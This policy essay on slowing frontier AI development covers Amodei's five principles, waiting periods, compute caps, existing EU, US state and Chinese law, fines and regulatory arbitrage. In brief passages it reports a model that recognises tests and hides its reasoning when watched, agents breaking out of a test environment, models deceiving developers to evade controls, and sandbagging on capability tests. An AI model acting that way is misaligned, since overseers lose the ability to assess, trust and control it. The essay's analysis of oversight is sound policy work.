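Even an honest developer may be unable to show that its model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra recognized tests as tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the June plan, the government could have stopped that release. But officials would have had to choose between blocking every model that nobody can assess, which would turn the safety floor into a halt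 of unknown length, and approving such models, which would leave the floor protecting nobody.

A bigger gap in the plan is that a developer could keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build a stronger one, because in June Amodei described the government's power as a check on release. But he also wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules.

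### The five principles of November

By November, Amodei wanted rules for training and internal use as well. His second essay proposes five principles that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the principles in similar terms.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a new model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it begins to train the model or use it internally. It also publishes serious incidents.
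2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or testers it licenses, examine the model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. The government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
4. **A speed limit.** Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones becomes 60 to 90 days and binds every frontier company. A qualified agency can extend it.
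5. **Pacing.** The agency sets capability thresholds. A company may not train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor, and that successor builds the next, without human involvement. The limit ends after a fixed time, however safe the model is. Under the fifth principle, by contrast, a company that improves its safety quickly enough can go as fast as it likes. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how much they would slow companies down.

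Companies write their own risk assessments, so evaluators are the main defence against cheating under all five principles. thezvi doubts that a law could specify these assessments so that a determined company couldn't game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept its own policy alongside it.

The opposite worry is that officials will abuse the power to block models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the regulators. This is a little unfair, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But a process cannot settle what counts as an unacceptable risk while experts disagree.

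*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) shows how an auditor could check a waiting period. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with the auditor. For a set number of days after that, the company could use that version internally only to test its safety. The wait would be ten days at first and might rise to ninety. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was too weak for the rule would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early, for example to counter another model already causing damage. The hash would prove when the wait began, but the auditor would also need the company's records to find out whether anyone had used the model since.

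The wait would probably delay advanced AI by only a few months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that 60 to 90 days per model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches a similar figure for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland therefore recommends a longer wait. The two estimates aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

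### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI development. The government would set the numbers for each, and the numbers below are the group's examples.

| Option | What the government measures | What brings relief | Who would catch cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all computing power serves outside customers | A system under which training can safely resume | Auditors and whistleblowers |
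| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Tests showing that capabilities are growing slowly enough | Auditors, and anyone who reads the published research |
| Older models only | Whether the AI used for AI research finished training at least nine months ago | The passing of time | Auditors who review what AI systems do inside the company |
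| Ceiling on risk | Whether a company's estimated existential risk is below 1% a month | Better safeguards, or a higher ceiling if China speeds up | Independent assessors with employee-level access |

The pause needs the least preparation, so the group would start with it, move on to either minimum shares or older models, and eventually adopt the risk ceiling. The group is confident that strict limits make sense once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

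Minimum shares would leave only 5 percent of a company's computing power for making models more capable. A company might label capability work as safety research, and the two are often hard to tell apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make each company publish whatever it does with its safety share. A company that used this share to develop a stronger model would pay the whole cost and give its rivals the results. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. For this reason, the group suggests starting the safety share at 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

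Another loophole is for an outside customer to generate training data with a company's models and send it back to the company. To close it, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A company might also train its models to do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by searching the company's research records for attempts to suppress it.

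The risk ceiling would reward what the public wants, because a company could speed up whenever it could show that doing so was safe. But the example figure of 1 percent a month for each company is alarming. With three companies, it adds up to about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over eighteen months. The group accepts that much risk because it assumes that unrestrained development would carry a 75 percent risk, though it acknowledges that American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The ceiling also depends on assessors' opinions, which a government could influence against a company it disliked. A share of computing power would be harder to manipulate in this way.

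In November, two members of the group proposed a simpler version of the minimum shares. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then cap capabilities research at 15 percent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration they expect from automated research by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make advanced AI safe, and would use it to set up a more lasting system.

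### A halt

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. An international deal to slow development would then replace the pause. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. The AI Futures Project's first option would be one way to enforce the pause. Some progress would continue during the pause, since people could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company that expected a pause could generate training data in advance.

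Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A permanent ban needs no rule for when to lift it, but regulators would need a way to recognize a forbidden model before it is finished. If capabilities jumped unexpectedly during training, a developer could break the ban by accident. A pause on all frontier training avoids this problem by stopping harmless models too.

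Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) thinks a country that halted might later have to resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice, and warns that lawmakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a better one.

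### What could a limit count?

| Object of the limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inspectors can trace chips | Better methods get more out of the same compute |
| Compute spent on AI research | Slows the search for better methods too | Companies can disguise research as something else |
| Capability scores | Closest to what makes a model dangerous | Companies can game the tests |
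| Time between releases | Anyone can check it | Progress continues inside the company |
| Internal use of new models | Acts directly on AI that builds AI | Researchers carry on with slightly older models |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify because frontier training takes a great many chips. But the same compute yields more capability as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer under a constant cap could train a model that would originally have required eight times the permitted amount. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and is sceptical of compute caps on their own. The compute needed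 for the most compute-intensive innovations doubled each year, so a cap on research compute would increasingly hold those back, but developers could still find innovations that need little compute.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a finished model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that some kinds of training add far more capability per unit of compute than others, and that a model becomes more capable when its user gives it tools such as web search.

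Compute may still be good enough for deciding which models a law covers, as long as the threshold rises as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year, while one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run at the time would cover 14 to 16 a year until 2028.

A cap on research compute holds back new methods as well as large training runs. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes the case that most worries supporters of limits, in which AI accelerates progress through better software alone. For the period when AI does much of the research, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth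 of the compute would advance about six times more slowly (plausible range 3.5 to 8 times). A cap would therefore still slow progress after automation, though less than proportionally.

Longer gaps between releases would do much less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such gaps as pacing. Even a gap between training runs may achieve little if research continues. Anthropic kept up small-scale research during its six-week pretraining delay, and in Lifland's model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

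A limit on internal use and a cap on research compute could offset each other's weaknesses. The cap slows research from the first day, but most of the time it gains comes while models are still fairly weak. The limit on internal use, a nine-month rule, does little now and more later, when AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as about equal to the limit or slightly better, but would combine the two if politics allowed.

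### What happens when a limit lifts?

A developer that has obeyed a limit for two years may be able to make up the lost progress in a few months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only under two conditions. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it. Second, progress must then be able to return largely to where it would have been. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research meets the second condition rather well, because the company keeps its chips. In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on this research. If a law reduced that share to 15 percent and then expired, the company could immediately more than quadruple its research compute.

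The AI Futures Project compares this unused capacity to dry tinder, and considers it a greater danger for a long international agreement than for a short American limit. A law could reduce the danger by raising the cap in small steps, and by allowing training while research continues. annawang lets developers keep training during the wait because they would otherwise save up better methods and make a bigger jump afterwards.

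### Measurement and the cost of delay

Supporters of floors object that pace cannot be measured. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing to a pause. Amodei offers the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model, but The New Indian Express argues that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

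That is a serious problem between countries, but a smaller one at home, where inspectors can enter developers' facilities. They can check a model's age or a company's use of its chips without knowing how capable the model is. To enforce a safety floor, they must judge whether the model is safe, which is harder, as Astra showed. If measurement is the main worry, a crude limit on pace may be easier to enforce than a demanding floor.

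Delay could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the timing decision to that of a heart patient facing a dangerous operation, who may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon but could die first. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports his conclusion that a brief pause just before full deployment can be worthwhile, but very long delays rarely are.

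About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if a year's delay meant losing all of those lives, it would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent could easily believe that a well-used year would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent could not, however well developers used the time.

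The economic cost of a limit depends on which activities it still allows. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that, with enough data centres, existing models could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped today. A cap on research would free computing power for customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would support a slowdown only under stated conditions. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to shift resources from that research to uses such as serving customers and building applications.

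Other critics doubt the danger itself. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and argues that, if so, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. It recommends making society more resilient instead. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that AI agents can do terrible damage but also expects less sweeping measures to be enough. These critics should object least to the nine-month rule, because it would hardly slow developers if AI contributed little to AI research.

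### When AI builds AI

Supporters of limits reply that floors work only while people can test models about as fast as developers make them. Suppose a thorough test takes two months and AI has cut the time between models to two weeks. By the time the testers finish, the developer has made four newer models. The law must then either let the developer continue during testing, so that testers are always examining a model it has already replaced, or make it wait for the results, which turns the floor into a limit on pace.

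Nobody knows how soon this will happen. IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less evidence about how much automation would speed up capabilities or what risks it would bring. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* therefore recommends preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. The AI Futures Project's idea of trying a 5 to 20 percent minimum for safety research would fit that advice.

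Amodei and Lifland agree that testing before release isn't enough, but they disagree about whether a limit should depend on safety. Amodei would block a model only if safety has fallen behind, which avoids delaying harmless progress. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for that and prefers to cap compute. His position is stronger while models like Astra can tell when they are being tested, but Amodei's approach should replace a fixed cap if testers learn to assess such models reliably.

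### Do limits on the leaders help challengers?

A law that restricts only the most advanced models should give smaller companies time to catch up, but Le Pogam expects the reverse. He argues that when rules target companies with large legal teams, those companies end up writing the rules and shutting others out.

Whether a limit on pace favours the leader or a challenger depends largely on its form. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a measure of capability and a challenger scores 80. A ceiling of 100 stops the leader while the challenger catches up. If every company may instead improve by 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. Capping research at 15 percent of each company's compute also favours the leader, because a company with ten times as many chips can still use ten times as many for research. The waiting period slows the leader more than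 the challenger if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, since the challenger could use each new model immediately until it caught up.

Even under a ceiling, a challenger that caught up would suddenly need the evaluators, secure data centres and lawyers that the leader already had. Public funding for the evaluators and time to prepare would help. Without that support, challengers might choose to stay just below the threshold, leaving only the current leaders at the frontier.

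## How much of this power do governments already have?

No law in force in December 2026 caps how fast an AI developer may advance, but several laws already bind frontier developers. The European Union and China can keep a model off their markets, and California can fine a developer that hides a serious incident. These laws give governments little authority to stop a training run.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | What the authority can stop |
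|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for the most capable models) | Providers that offer a model in the EU, generally above 10^25 operations of training | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release and continued sale in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Nothing; it punishes afterwards |
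| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing; it punishes afterwards |
| China's rules on generative AI | Services open to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Launch and continued service |

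### What the EU can order

The AI Act's strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks from developing or using it, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and examine a model directly. Under *Article 93*, it can also request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses can be fined under *Article 101*, which sets the same 3 percent maximum for all violations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information,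 but Article 101 contains no separate limit for that.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention training. The Commission could argue that slowing development is one way to reduce a risk that comes from it. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Hugging Face attack exposed this gap, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

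According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU rules can apply to a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The rules probably don't cover a model used only to help researchers build its successor, which is the use Amodei wants to slow down with a waiting period.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act offers one way to limit the pace of development. If a provider under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offered, without agreeing on it beforehand, to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. If the Commission made these offers binding, each company would know that the others could be fined for not waiting. But a developer that preferred to race would not make an offer.

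### What American states can order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to tell the public and the state what they are doing about catastrophic risk. The text published by Counsel Stack defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must write their own safety frameworks and follow them. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally, which EU law may not cover.

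SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under this law.

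The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, so a developer there can't rely only on its own assurances. Verification is still voluntary in the April 2026 version of California's SB 813, so the bill would give the state no power over a developer that chose not to take part.

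### What China can order

China has the firmest control over releases. Under rules from 2023, a company must assess a public chatbot's security and file the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Officials test the service themselves and can hold back the filing, so the filing works like a licence. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, with little on whether a model could escape its developer's control.

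By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. A state can evidently make companies wait for permission without stopping them from competing. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. China's formal AI rules therefore leave a gap for internal research, much like Europe's, although its government has many informal ways to pressure companies.

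### What the US government can do today

The US government's most active power over AI is export control. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also put the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Such measures affect who can get chips abroad, but they don't limit what an American developer does with chips at home.

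Emergency powers are of limited use for controlling AI developers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it doesn't cover a purely domestic training run. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. His order only required information, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president who ordered a general halt without a statute would also face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

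The government can refuse to buy from developers that don't meet its safety terms, but a developer may value its lead more than the contract. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. This makes published promises partly enforceable, though a company can avoid FTC action by openly changing its policy before it changes its behaviour.

Federal testing of frontier models remains voluntary. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposals went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

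### What the bills would add

A month later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop training. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. A developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

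This power would close the gap around internal models, but the Secretary could use it only when a particular model poses an imminent danger. The Secretary couldn't use it to hold every developer to a steady pace. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That standard leaves room for fast development, because a developer that expects its next model to cure diseases could defend a considerable risk of disaster, and a more optimistic forecast would strengthen its defence.

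Rep. Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would let the government give a developer emergency orders, but only after an incident. Senate bill S. 2938, according to the text on congress.wiki, would ban developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and all of the bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump has opposed pacing, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. About 31 Republican representatives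 and 11 Republican senators would therefore have to vote with the Democrats.

### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress can also take power away from the states by passing laws that override, or pre-empt, theirs. Its most direct attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

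That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC raised the same objection when the FTC proposed to declare that federal rules override some state AI laws.

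White House pressure can work without legal authority. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Later federal proposals paired pre-emption with federal requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a June draft that combined reporting duties and independent verification with a three-year limit on state legislation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".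 The FRONTIER Act then narrowed pre-emption to new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, fears that a freeze would leave states unable to respond to new risks: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's argument is good for AI rules in general but weaker for frontier laws, because SB 53 reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York largely copied SB 53.

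Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Amodei wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Timing also matters to supporters of binding law, because if a weak federal law overrode state laws before Congress agreed on a strong one, developers would face fewer requirements than they do now.

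### What regulators have done so far

The EU's AI Office began with technical discussions, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". It held these with developers for a year before its enforcement powers started. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

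After the summer's break-ins, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the matter as the law's first real test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that her staff still lacked an overall picture. Her staff had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

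Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and formal investigations as a possible later one, although several newspapers called this an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that several American states were investigating. The Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal of a frontier model by the start of December, but four months is too short to call that a failure.

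Staffing is a better reason for doubt. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports how few officials work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Would the fines stop a developer from racing?

A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For Meta, whose 2025 revenue topped $200 billion according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, that fine would be more than $6 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, less than three minutes of Meta's revenue.

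Suppose a developer with $100 billion in annual revenue breaks a rule and gains a three-month lead. The lead raises its revenue over those months by 20 percent, or $5 billion, and it keeps $3 billion of that after the cost of serving customers. The largest possible EU fine is also $3 billion. If the developer were certain to pay it, it would break even. If it had a one-in-four chance of paying, the expected fine would be $750 million, and the maximum would have to rise to $12 billion to remove the gain.

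The EU's law on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act, gives a rough idea of how often violations lead to fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports 20 preliminary findings of a violation since 2023 and fines against three companies. At a rate of three in twenty, the expected fine in the example falls to $450 million. This rate may understate enforcement, because some cases are still open and others ended when the company changed its behaviour. But it also leaves out violations that nobody discovered, which would lower it.

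Fast growth also makes the maximum fine smaller relative to current revenue, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. If the developer's revenue had tripled in a year to $100 billion, the maximum would be about $1 billion, less than four days of current revenue.

These penalties look small even compared with the expected penalty that deterred secret racing in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. That penalty was about 4 percent of the value of pacing, which covers all of a firm's future profits, so it would be around $40 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

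Large companies usually obey laws even when the penalty is small, because a violation can upset staff, investors and government customers. Most of the relevant developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice before the Commission could fine anyone, but signing it didn't require them to give up a lead over competitors.

Losing a market can cost a developer more than a fine. If the developer in the example earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and keeps 60 percent of that after costs, it loses $1 billion for every month it stays out. Three months would cost as much as the maximum fine, and the loss would begin immediately instead of after years of litigation. Withdrawing one model would cost less, since customers could use the developer's older ones, and it wouldn't stop the developer from using the withdrawn model in its own research.

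A court can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop prohibited conduct. If the company disobeys, the judge can keep raising the penalty and can jail the people responsible for contempt. Personal liability puts similar pressure on executives, because a company can pay a fine out of revenue but its executives must serve any prison sentence themselves. Under American law, chief executives already face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false financial reports. A pacing law could require them to certify their companies' training records too.

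The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day is less than 2 percent of Meta's daily revenue, so the criminal penalty for wilful disobedience would probably deter a company of that size more. But executives who fear prison may avoid writing down the evidence of danger that inspectors need.

### What present law does for the collective-action case

The case for binding law assumes that a state can bind all the developers that matter. Existing law supports this assumption for market access and safety disclosures. China requires companies to get permission before they launch a service, and the EU can demand information from American developers that sell there. No government has yet tried to make a frontier developer train more slowly, so the assumption remains untested for the pace of development.

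Current laws also give developers little assurance about their rivals. A company can read a rival's published safety framework, but that doesn't reveal how fast the rival is advancing or how much of its research is now done by AI. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would start to change this by adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. In an assurance game, those requirements could slow developers down even without a legal limit on the pace of development, if the audits were quick and rivals learned enough from the results. But a developer that wanted to race anyway could do so while complying with every disclosure rule.

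## Can a developer escape by moving or restructuring?

A developer that wants to keep racing could try to avoid a pacing law by training a model in one country, using it in a second and selling it in a third, or by never selling it at all. Arranging a business so that weaker rules apply is called regulatory arbitrage. Whether this works depends on what brings a company under the law, such as where it trains or whom it sells to.

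| Route | Hook that could catch it | Case the hook misses |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the headquarters | Place of incorporation, or sales to residents | Founders who start a new company abroad and sell nothing at home |
| Training in a foreign data centre | Nationality of the company, or control of its chips and cloud services | A foreign company with chips from elsewhere |
| Serving customers from abroad | Place of sale, or effects on residents | A company with no assets to seize |
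| Withholding a model | Sale of the developer's other products | A company that leaves the market altogether |
| Splitting the company | Common control of the parts | Separate companies linked only by contract |
| Using a model only internally | Place of training or place of use | A model that a company trains and uses abroad |

### Moving the company

Changing a company's legal home is mostly paperwork. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Tesla's shareholders approved the same move that June. Neither company had to move a factory. A developer could therefore easily escape a pacing law that covered only companies incorporated in the United States.

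American tax law has dealt with a similar trick since 2004. If an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent, the law still taxes the parent as American when the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it, unless the group does substantial business in the parent's country. A pacing law could copy this test.

Moving out of California would achieve even less. SB 53 has no specific language about activity within the state (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's and Illinois' laws cover models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can access.

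A court might allow a state less reach, because the US Constitution limits how far one state can burden business in the others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were elsewhere. That ban covered only sales within California, so the state would have a weaker case against a Texas company whose model no Californian used. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's narrower wording could help its law survive such a challenge.

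### Training and selling from abroad

A developer can avoid a law that covers only domestic training by using a data centre abroad. But Congress can regulate what American companies do in other countries, as it does when it punishes them for bribing foreign officials. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), so a pacing law would have to mention foreign training explicitly.

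Moving abroad does not exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act if it still sells in the EU. The Act can apply even if only a system's output is used there. But collecting a fine from a company abroad is harder. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

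A regulator can still try to cut off access. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. This reduced DeepSeek's user numbers but didn't affect its training.

A developer can also withhold its most dangerous model from a strict market and keep selling its others. If the law applies model by model, it then no longer covers the withheld model. Residents don't become much safer, since an agent that escapes from a data centre in Texas can attack a hospital in Lyon.

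### Splitting the company

A developer cannot stay under California's revenue threshold by moving its research into a small subsidiary. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the $500 million threshold includes the revenue of every affiliate, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. An investor with a large minority stake may not count as an affiliate, so a rich company could pay an independent laboratory to do its training.

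The threshold also misses a developer that is rich but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Even if it trained a large enough model, most of SB 53's duties wouldn't apply to it. Anthropic's proposed alternative threshold, $1 billion a year in research spending, would cover such a company once it spent that much.

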